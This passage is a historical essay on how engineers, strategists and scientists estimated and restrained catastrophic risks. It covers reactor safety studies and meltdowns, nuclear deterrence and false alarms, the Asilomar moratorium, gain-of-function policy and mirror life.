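Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Every route through the tree is a possible accident. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system, such as the emergency cooling, and works back to the combinations of broken parts, operator errors and maintenance errors that could cause it. Because engineers have failure rates for individual parts, they can calculate a failure rate for a whole system that has never failed.

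In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and the emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times that it is needed. That route to a melted core then has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Adding up all the routes gives the total:

$$F = \sum_i f_i \times P(\text{cooling fails} \mid i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of initial failure $i$. The team's total for core melts was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or about one melt every 200 years for 100 reactors. They expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant. They put the chance of an accident that would quickly kill 1,000 people or more at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. For 100 reactors that is one in a million per year, about the same chance they gave to a meteorite killing as many Americans.

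The estimated frequency of core melts surprised even Rasmussen. In May 1973, before his team had done much work on fault trees, he had told the AEC that a core melt with serious health consequences was a one-in-a-million event. According to Wellock, people in the agency had long considered any meltdown that unlikely. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000. The main contributors were small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once, rather than the huge pipe rupture that engineers had designed their safeguards to handle.

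### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that an emergency cooling system has two pumps, that either is enough, and that each fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fire, a flood or a mistake that a mechanic repeats on each pump. The chance of losing both is then

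$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0011$$

or about 1 in 1,000, ten times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third identical pump, exposed to the same cause, would improve the independent figure to one in a million and leave the real one at about 1 in 1,000.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it was at issue around 1970, when the AEC and the manufacturers were arguing about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when an upset in the plant required it. General Electric, one of the manufacturers, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, thought shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand demands, because a fire or a manufacturing defect could disable all the duplicate parts together. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays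 of a reactor in West Germany. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC official who later recruited Rasmussen, called General Electric's figure "nonsense".

In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was revising its draft, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire disabled one reactor's emergency core cooling, and the operators kept the fuel under water with pumps meant for other purposes.

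The team did allow for common causes, but critics doubted that it had allowed enough. It had conceded that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that mattered. In 1977 the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the committee praised the method, but the executive summary had presented very low probabilities with more assurance than the data allowed. The committee could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but it was "certain that the error bands are understated", as quoted in *Reactor Safety*, a set of MIT lecture notes. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

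### Three Mile Island and the defence of the study

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at a reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor shut down as intended, and a relief valve opened to let out excess pressure but then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water was pouring out, but a misleading gauge led the operators to believe that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. More than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak. About half the core melted, but the containment building held. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, the accident injured nobody and released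 only a small amount of radioactive material.

The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, and Rasmussen's team had put both near the top of its list of contributors to risk. Wellock calls the study prophetic for this reason, and the accident did much to restore its reputation. His defence seems fair, though limited, because the fault trees had directed attention to the right kind of accident when most regulators were still worrying about giant pipe breaks.

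But the study's defenders can't claim that it made anyone safer at Three Mile Island, because the NRC put its insights into the rules only after the accident. The operators also deliberately turned down a system that was working, for reasons that made sense given the readings they had. Fault trees represent that kind of decision poorly, unlike a forgotten step or a broken pump.

### What 20,000 reactor-years show

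Two worse accidents followed. In April 1986 a power surge during a safety test blew apart a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami then flooded its emergency generators. Three reactors lost cooling, and their cores melted over the next few days. One wave had disabled the backup power of several reactors, which was the problem of the two pumps on a much larger scale. Both Chernobyl and Fukushima rated 7 on the international seven-point scale, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that no accident since has rated above 4.

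The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, counted 20,551 reactor-years of operation worldwide as of January 2026. At Rasmussen's estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melting per reactor-year, we should expect about one melted core over that much operation.

| What to count | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | about 1 in 6,900 |
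| Melted cores, with three at Fukushima | 5 | about 1 in 4,100 |

Counting melted cores is closer to what Rasmussen's team estimated, which was the yearly chance that a given reactor will melt. By that count, the observed rate was five times their estimate, just inside the uncertainty they gave of a factor of five in either direction.

The three cores at Fukushima were not independent events, so counting accidents rather than cores is a better way to judge how much of the excess might be chance. If the true rate of accidents were 1 in 20,000, the probability of three or more in this time would be about 9%. The record therefore suggests that the true rate was higher, but doesn't establish it. Three events are so few that the record fits any constant rate between roughly 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 33,000.

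If major accidents with a large release were one-in-a-million events, as experts had earlier judged, the chance of having seen two by now, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, would be about 1 in 5,000. The record is therefore strong evidence against that judgment, but only weak evidence against the figure that Rasmussen's team calculated.

None of this is quite a fair test of the study. Rasmussen's team considered only the water-cooled reactors then in use in the United States, whereas Chernobyl had a Soviet design with graphite in its core and no American-style containment building. The team also warned readers not to apply its figure to the reactors of the year 2000, because it expected those to be safer. American water-cooled power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years, and one core has melted. If the risk were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown by now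 would be about 20%, so the American record alone hardly contradicts the estimate.

The worldwide average also mixes old reactors with new ones, and reactors from before Three Mile Island with reactors that engineers modified because of it, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a plant that opens this year. The accident count is also debatable, because it leaves out smaller, partial meltdowns in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Lucens in Switzerland in 1969. Including those would raise the observed rate.

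Rasmussen's team estimated consequences less accurately. They thought a typical core melt would do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant, and the largest sum they reported was $14 billion, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. In 2016 the Japanese government expected compensation and decontamination after Fukushima to cost about 13.5 trillion yen, roughly twice the team's maximum after allowing for inflation. Their estimates of deaths were closer, since radiation killed few people or none soon after the accident. But more than 2,000 people in the prefecture died from the strain of evacuation and displacement, and the team had counted only deaths from radiation.

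### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought Three Mile Island pointed to a problem that no calculation would fix. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified technologies by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can stop to work out what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department seldom disrupts the others. Reactors have both properties. Perrow argued that a system with both will eventually have an accident whatever its operators do. He called this a normal accident because it results from the nature of the system, even if it happens rarely.

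Extra safety devices can make things worse, because they add complexity and so create new ways for small failures to combine. Perrow also thought that the complexity of such plants calls for operators on the spot who are free to improvise, while their tight coupling calls for strict central control, because it leaves no time to improvise. He did not think that one organisation could do both, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

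A June 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows what he meant. The plant lost all the water supply to its steam generators after 12 pieces of equipment failed and an operator pressed the wrong pair of poorly marked buttons. Devanney points out in *lies damned lies and probabilistic*, a critique of risk assessment, that the NRC's later event tree reduced the 12 failures to three. Analysts could draw the tree after the incident, but they would have struggled to include that combination of events beforehand.

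Around the same time, a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts began studying organisations that had far fewer accidents than expected. They watched air traffic controllers and went to sea on American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets within seconds of one another on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons. Much of the crew is young and leaves within a few years. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported that crews followed the formal hierarchy in quiet periods, but when the pace rose, decisions moved to whoever had the relevant skill. Even a junior sailor who saw something wrong could stop a landing. Several people watched each step, training was continuous, and officers treated small errors as information.

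This directly answers Perrow's contradiction, because the same crew was centralised at one time and decentralised at another. The answer is weaker for reactors because it depends on practice. A carrier's crew may land aircraft dozens of times a day, so mistakes show up quickly, and most are survivable, whereas no one can rehearse a real meltdown. These organisations had become reliable largely through trial and error, which the worst dangers rule out. La Porte himself denied claiming that good organisation could prevent every accident. His group had described what some very reliable organisations did, but had not shown that another organisation would become as reliable by copying them.

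Perrow's theory predicts that an accident will come "eventually" but gives no rate, so it is compatible with one melted core in 4,000 reactor-years or one in 4 million. A country deciding whether to build reactors needs to know the rate. Fukushima also fits the theory poorly, since there was nothing mysterious about how seawater disabled the generators.

### Deterrence in theory and in the archives

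The theory of nuclear deterrence is an unusually pure product of deliberate reasoning, because its authors had to work out how to avoid a kind of war that nobody had ever fought. The economist Thomas Schelling developed much of it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He treated a nuclear confrontation as a contest between governments that each want to avoid disaster and that each choose according to what they expect the other to do. If an attack would gain a government $G$ and retaliation would cost it $L$, a chance $p$ of retaliation is enough to deter it when

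$$pL > G$$

A threat can work without being certain, or even very likely, to be carried out. If the threatened loss is a hundred times as large as the gain from ignoring the threat, any chance above 1% that it will be carried out is enough to deter.

Schelling argued that each side is safer if its opponent's weapons, as well as its own, can survive an attack, because neither then has to rush to strike first out of fear that the other is about to. He also asked how a government could credibly threaten a nuclear war that would destroy it too. His answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government doesn't promise to start a war but enters a crisis that might get out of hand, and the shared danger puts pressure on the opponent to back down.

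That answer makes accidents part of the theory. If leaders had perfect control over their forces, a crisis would carry no such danger and this kind of threat would be empty. Schelling worried about false alarms, but he stressed that an accident causes a war only if it leads someone to decide to start one. He wanted governments to arrange their forces so that nobody would have to make that decision in a hurry.

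The political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether the organisations holding the weapons behaved as such a strategy requires. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used declassified American military records to test Perrow's view against that of the high-reliability group. He had expected the records to support the high-reliability group, but they mostly supported Perrow.

Several of his cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. One night a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which signaled pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. A few days later, radar operators in New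 Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon while a test tape simulating such an attack was running, and the operators confused the two.

Sagan also found a military version of the two-pump problem, in which an extra safeguard created a new route to the disaster it was meant to prevent. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber with hydrogen bombs flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a communications line had merely failed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed onto the sea ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base and set off a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost the radar and the aircraft checking on it at the same moment, and they might well have concluded that the Soviets had attacked.

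Defenders of deterrence can reply that none of these incidents led to war and people caught each error before it escalated. Sagan answered that something outside the safety plan, like the officer with a car, often stopped the error. He also found that military organisations learned little from such events, because commanders had reasons to blame individuals, classify the details and protect their programmes.

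### Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where officers used satellites to watch for American missile launches. Tensions were high after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. A siren sounded, and the screen showed that one missile had been launched from the United States. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable and soon reported four more launches.

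Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported that it was a false alarm. A missile would take less than half an hour to arrive, and the country's leaders would need most of that time to decide on a response. His staff could not confirm the launches visually, and ground radar could not detect any missiles until they were much closer.

Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He had worked on the satellite system as an engineer and knew that the military had put it into service with faults. He also told the journalist David Hoffman in 1999 that he had had a gut feeling, though he remembered thinking the odds were about even. When the minutes passed and nothing arrived, he knew he had been right. Investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflecting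 off high clouds as the flare of missile engines. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date during the alarm.

How close this came to war is less clear than the popular story suggests. Petrov had no power to launch anything. When an international group honoured him in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered a nuclear strike on a warning from one system, without confirmation from ground radar and other sources. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. An event tree for that night would have several more branches after Petrov's decision, and nobody can say how likely each was to end well. It would also have to include the tension of that autumn, which made his superiors more likely to believe a false report.

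### Luck and the arithmetic of survival

Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar of nuclear history, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that governments and many scholars wrongly treat the absence of nuclear war in such cases as proof that leaders can control a nuclear crisis. He argues that disaster was sometimes avoided despite a failure of control, or for reasons unrelated to control, and that this should be called luck. During the missile crisis, for example, American leaders planning a possible invasion of Cuba did not know that Soviet forces there already had short-range nuclear weapons, so they could not have been managing that danger.

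Pelopidas's point seems strongest as a warning about evidence. If we cannot tell control from luck in the cases we know most about, we should not treat a long peace as proof that a method works. One can object that "luck" is too vague to measure, and that a person who doubts a computer is a safeguard like any other, since the Soviet military had assigned a trained officer to judge the warning. But it had not chosen Petrov for his willingness to disbelieve the system, and he thought that another officer might have passed the alarm on. To count him as a safeguard, we would need to know how many of his colleagues would also have doubted the warning.

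Some simple arithmetic shows how little the peace proves. Two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is $r$ each year, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one is

$$P(\text{no war}) = (1 - r)^{77}$$

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of no war from 1949 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
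| 1% | 46% |
| 5% | 2% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. The chance of avoiding war for that long is 93% at a yearly risk of 0.1% and 46% at 1%. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely in 1949 should now give the lower one a probability of about two-thirds. Someone who began at ten to one in favour of 1% should still favour it by five to one. The difference matters in practice, because a risk of 1% a year makes war more likely than not within 70 years, while 0.1% takes about 700. The calculation assumes the same risk every year, although the danger was presumably far greater in October 1962 than in most other months.

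The alternative is to build an estimate from parts, as Rasmussen did. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for cryptography, tried this in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He assumed that crises as grave as the Cuban missile crisis occur about once every 50 years, a rate of 2% a year. He then assumed a 10% to 50% chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a further 10% to 50% chance that its use would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these numbers gives a range of 0.02% to 0.5% a year for this one route to war. The structure is sound, but the last two numbers are guesses, whereas Rasmussen at least had failure records for his valves. Hellman's range also leaves out wars that begin with a false alarm outside a crisis.

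### How the warnings fared

With reactors, somebody identified the danger in time, often down to the particular fault. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, but the plant was running at low power and they recovered. An engineer at the company that had built the reactors at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island wrote memos urging it to warn its customers, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident there. In 1983 Soviet engineers found that inserting the control rods in a reactor of the Chernobyl type could briefly raise its power. They told the other plants but did not fix the fault, which helped destroy the Chernobyl reactor three years later when its operators tried to shut it down.

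The best estimate of the danger was roughly right for core melts but too low for the cost of an accident. An NRC history treats Three Mile Island as the turning point after which the agency paid more attention to severe accidents and human factors. The analysis had been available for four years by then, but regulators did little with it until they had an accident to learn from.

When precautions became expensive, plant owners in some places still took them and others did not. American owners paid for many changes after 1979. In Japan, engineers at Tokyo Electric Power, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's defences were designed for less than 6. Managers asked for further study, and the company had not built a higher sea wall when a wave of about the calculated height struck in March 2011.

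People saw the danger from nuclear weapons early too. Scientists in the bomb project warned of an arms race before the first test, and by the late 1950s American analysts were studying accidental and unauthorised explosions. Their work led to safeguards including coded locks on warheads. In 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of a warhead exploding by accident be below one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in a crash or fire. There was no comparable limit for the risk of war, and nobody knows whether any estimate of that risk has been correct. Governments changed more in response to crises and accidents than to calculations. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders after the Cuban crisis, and the US Air Force stopped its routine flights with nuclear bombs after the crash near Thule.

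Nuclear-armed states have chosen not to use their nuclear weapons since 1945, even in wars they were failing to win. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using them, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without using them. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, Schelling called the sixty years since Hiroshima astonishing and gave much of the credit to a shared convention against any nuclear use. Written limits on weapons have been easier to abandon. The United States left the treaty restricting missile defences in 2002 to build such defences. In 2019 it left the treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

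## Biologists who halted their own research: Asilomar and mirror life

Physicists who checked whether the first atomic bomb test and particle colliders could cause a catastrophe found no reason to stop. In 1974, a group of biologists asked their whole field to stop certain experiments before anyone had shown that they were dangerous, and the field complied. Fifty years later, another group, including people who had worked towards creating mirror-image life, concluded that nobody should make it. Between these two cases, virologists argued over research that makes viruses spread more easily and found it much harder to agree on limits.

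### The moratorium of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. By 1973 researchers in California could cut DNA at chosen points, join the pieces and put them into bacteria, which copied the new DNA each time they divided. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed an experiment of this kind. He had planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the work after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria got out and infected people.

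In April 1974 Berg met a small group at MIT that included James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure. Their open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on 26 July with eleven signatures, including Berg's and Baltimore's. The signatories asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, one type involved animal tumour viruses and the other would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. They admitted that they were worried about potential harm and had few data on actual harm.

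Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it, and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

### Matching containment to risk

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. They knew too little to say which experiments were dangerous, so they agreed to sort experiments by estimated risk, from minimal to high, and to require containment that matched the estimate. Berg and four co-organisers set out this rule in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975). They conceded that the first estimates would be largely intuitive and expected to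 revise them as evidence came in.

Physical containment meant laboratory practice and equipment, from ordinary care at the bench to sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. A single mistake is unlikely to defeat both, because a worker who spills a flask breaches the physical barrier but leaves the bacteria just as weak. The combination therefore avoids much of the trouble that reactor engineers had with duplicate pumps. The scientists also agreed not to do some experiments for the time being, including those that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

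In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the rule into detailed guidelines. They set four levels of physical containment and banned several kinds of experiment. For one class of weakened bacteria, they required that the inserted DNA survive in no more than one cell in 100 million under natural conditions.

NIH began relaxing the guidelines within three years, after specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists also tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed only modest precautions. This history fits the pattern of early caution and testing that Morone and Woodhouse described.

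Institutions must still follow the guidelines to receive NIH funding. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a single policy for all biohazards and cutting the paperwork for low-risk work.

### Why the moratorium held

A few physicists had tried something similar in 1939, when they asked colleagues not to publish work on nuclear fission that might help Germany. A team in Paris published anyway, and the others soon followed. Berg's group had better conditions. Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and the people who ran the best of them had signed the letter. Most laboratories depended on a small number of public funders, and a scientist who ignored the request would have risked funding and reputation. The letter covered a short list of experiments, so other work could continue, and the planned conference meant the pause would be short.

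There was also little money at stake, because the technique had no practical application by the time of the conference. But commercial interest was already growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause, and named two of the letter's signatories as inventors. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines appeared.

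The rules came under more strain once researchers had something to gain by breaking them. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA as a carrier before NIH had certified it. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The breach harmed nobody, but it suggests that scientists complied in 1974 partly because they had little to lose by doing so.

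### What Asilomar left out

The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Nearly all the decision-makers were scientists, although some lawyers took part and journalists watched. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the effort in 1975 but called it inadequate, because scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. Critics argue more broadly that by defining the danger as a laboratory accident, the scientists chose a problem they were qualified to solve and left aside those that would have required other people to rule on their work.

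The critics have a strong case on weapons. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while secretly building a programme to make weapons with the techniques discussed there, and no containment rule would have affected that programme.

Defenders of the meeting, including Berg, reply that three and a half days was barely enough to agree on safety, and that a debate on weapons and ethics would have prevented any agreement. They add that scientists raised the alarm in public, against their own interest, and got rules in place before any accident. This seems a fair defence of what the meeting did about accidents. It is a less convincing defence of leaving out the public, because public involvement in Cambridge, Massachusetts, later led to a delay but not the ban that scientists had feared. The city council halted the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT in 1976, and a panel of residents who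 were not scientists spent months hearing evidence. The work was then allowed to resume with a few extra safeguards.

Some of the signatories regretted the letter for the opposite reason. Watson came to think that the danger had been imaginary and the rules a waste of time. According to Distillations, Berg told a television interviewer in March 1977 that the letter had been right "in that time and place" but that he did not know whether he would do it again. By 2008 he was recommending the approach to others, but he warned that scientists in publicly funded institutions had to act early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

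### Asilomar for artificial intelligence

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, a location chosen deliberately. The meeting produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Thousands of people later signed them, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

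The principles called on developers to cooperate so that they would not cut corners on safety, to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, and to strictly control systems that could improve themselves. They covered ethics, weapons and the sharing of benefits, which critics said the first Asilomar had ignored.

But the meeting copied the setting of the 1975 conference more than its method of restraining research. Berg's letter had named particular experiments, asked people to stop them and led to conditions on grants. The AI principles named no experiment or system to stop and set no threshold at which a developer must act, and no funder or regulator enforced them. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but its resolution created no legal duty. A company could sign the principles without changing its work, and nobody could have shown that it had broken them.

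The omission is understandable because much of the leading AI research in 2017 already took place in companies that had invested large sums, and the participants disagreed about how capable AI would become and when. They acknowledged this disagreement in one principle, which advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. It is hard to write a rule like the one of 1975 without agreeing on what the danger is or when it begins.

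### Making viruses more transmissible

Virologists faced a danger that was easier to specify, but some of them had built careers on studying it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

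In December an American government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. The advisory board changed its mind in March after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing more about the benefits. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer, and most of the research resumed in 2013.

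The researchers argued that their work showed which changes to look for in wild viruses and gave governments a reason to prepare vaccines. Critics answered that the same change can have different effects in different strains, that few countries collect samples fast enough to use such a warning, and that vaccine makers do not need a more transmissible virus. The critics seem to be right that the practical benefits were smaller than the advocates suggested. But the experiments did show that H5N1 could spread between mammals through the air, which some virologists had doubted.

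The estimates of risk differed far more. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby started from the past record of infections in high-containment laboratories, about two for every 1,000 years of a laboratory's operation. They put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%:

$$0.002 \times 0.05 = 0.0001 \qquad\qquad 0.002 \times 0.6 = 0.0012$$

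The result is an estimated chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Multiplying this by the possible death toll of a flu pandemic gives an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does such work. Fouchier objected that average laboratories were a poor guide to his own, whose staff wore protective equipment, were vaccinated and could take antiviral drugs. By multiplying the effects of these precautions, he estimated that a virus would escape and spread less than once in tens of billions of years, which is longer than the universe has existed.

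Fouchier was right that his laboratory was better than average. But his figure, like the smallest collider estimates, leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong. The precautions are also not independent, because a worker who doesn't know a sample is dangerous won't use any of them. Something like this happened in 2014, when the US Centers for Disease Control found that one of its laboratories had sent out a supposedly harmless flu sample that was contaminated with H5N1. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has a weakness, because it assumes that the altered virus would spread in people much as ordinary flu does, and nobody knows whether it would.

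That accident and two others at federal laboratories changed policy more than the calculations did. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It replaced the pause with a review panel in December 2017. By 2019 the panel had cleared projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

### The American rules in 2026

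The argument became political after 2020, when some people suspected that the virus behind Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen dangerous new properties. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bans federal funding for it. The ban covers seven kinds of result, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. It applies to research that seeks such a result, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences could seriously harm society.

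Under the U.S. government's policy on high-risk life sciences research, a single independent body reviews borderline projects, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition. The virologist Wain-Hobson, who argues for the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads it as covering the 2011 bird flu experiments.

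Earlier American rules applied mostly to listed pathogens, whereas the new policy can apply to any pathogen. This closes a gap, because nobody can list a pathogen that does not yet exist, but it also makes it harder to tell which research is covered. The policy bans a category of research, yet under a footnote, readers are to weigh the benefit for medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Deciding what the ban covers therefore still requires the judgment that the ban was supposed to replace.

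Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, so the rule seems poorly matched to the fear of a pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

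Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. The policy does not bind laboratories that take no federal money. According to its text, stopping privately funded work would require a new law.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, some of which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror organism would consist entirely of reversed molecules and be able to reproduce. None exists, and making one would require major scientific advances.

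In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that nobody should make one unless compelling evidence shows that it would be safe. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, and two of them wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might be possible within 10 to 30 years. A 299-page technical report gave the evidence. The argument depends on several claims:

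- Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to notice mirror bacteria or to destroy them.
- The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria would mostly be unable to attack mirror ones.
- Mirror bacteria could find enough food to grow, although they would start at a disadvantage because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them.
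- Once they were established in soil or water, people could not remove them.

The first two claims extend well-tested biology. The third is less certain because everything else depends on how fast the bacteria could grow on available nutrients. Reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect a host, a point British government advisers raised, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news. Nobody can settle the matter by direct observation without making the organism. The authors concluded that the danger was plausible and the harm possibly irreversible, but did not claim to know how likely it was.

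They could make a firm recommendation without a probability because society would lose little by giving up mirror organisms. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so a ban on the organisms would mainly rule out research driven by curiosity, and might make some manufacturing less convenient. The benefits of bird flu research could not be separated from the danger so cleanly, since its advocates claimed that they came from the dangerous virus itself.

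Several of the authors had the long-term goal of creating a mirror organism, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports, but their own analysis changed their minds. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped after studying the risks. People rarely give up a research programme because of an argument, so their decision is some evidence that they found the argument convincing. It is weaker evidence that others will be convinced, because the goal was still distant and these scientists could move to related research.

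In 1975, Asilomar matched containment to risk, assuming that some level of containment would be enough. But Adamala and her colleagues doubted that any level would be, given human error and the possibility of deliberate release. *Mirror Life*, published in July 2026 by the American research organisation RAND, also rejects waiting to manage harms as they appear and calls prevention the only reliable defence. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND's researchers expect few reliable warning signs. They want the United States to seek agreement with China and other scientific powers, since secrecy or a pact among allies alone could provoke the race it was meant to prevent.

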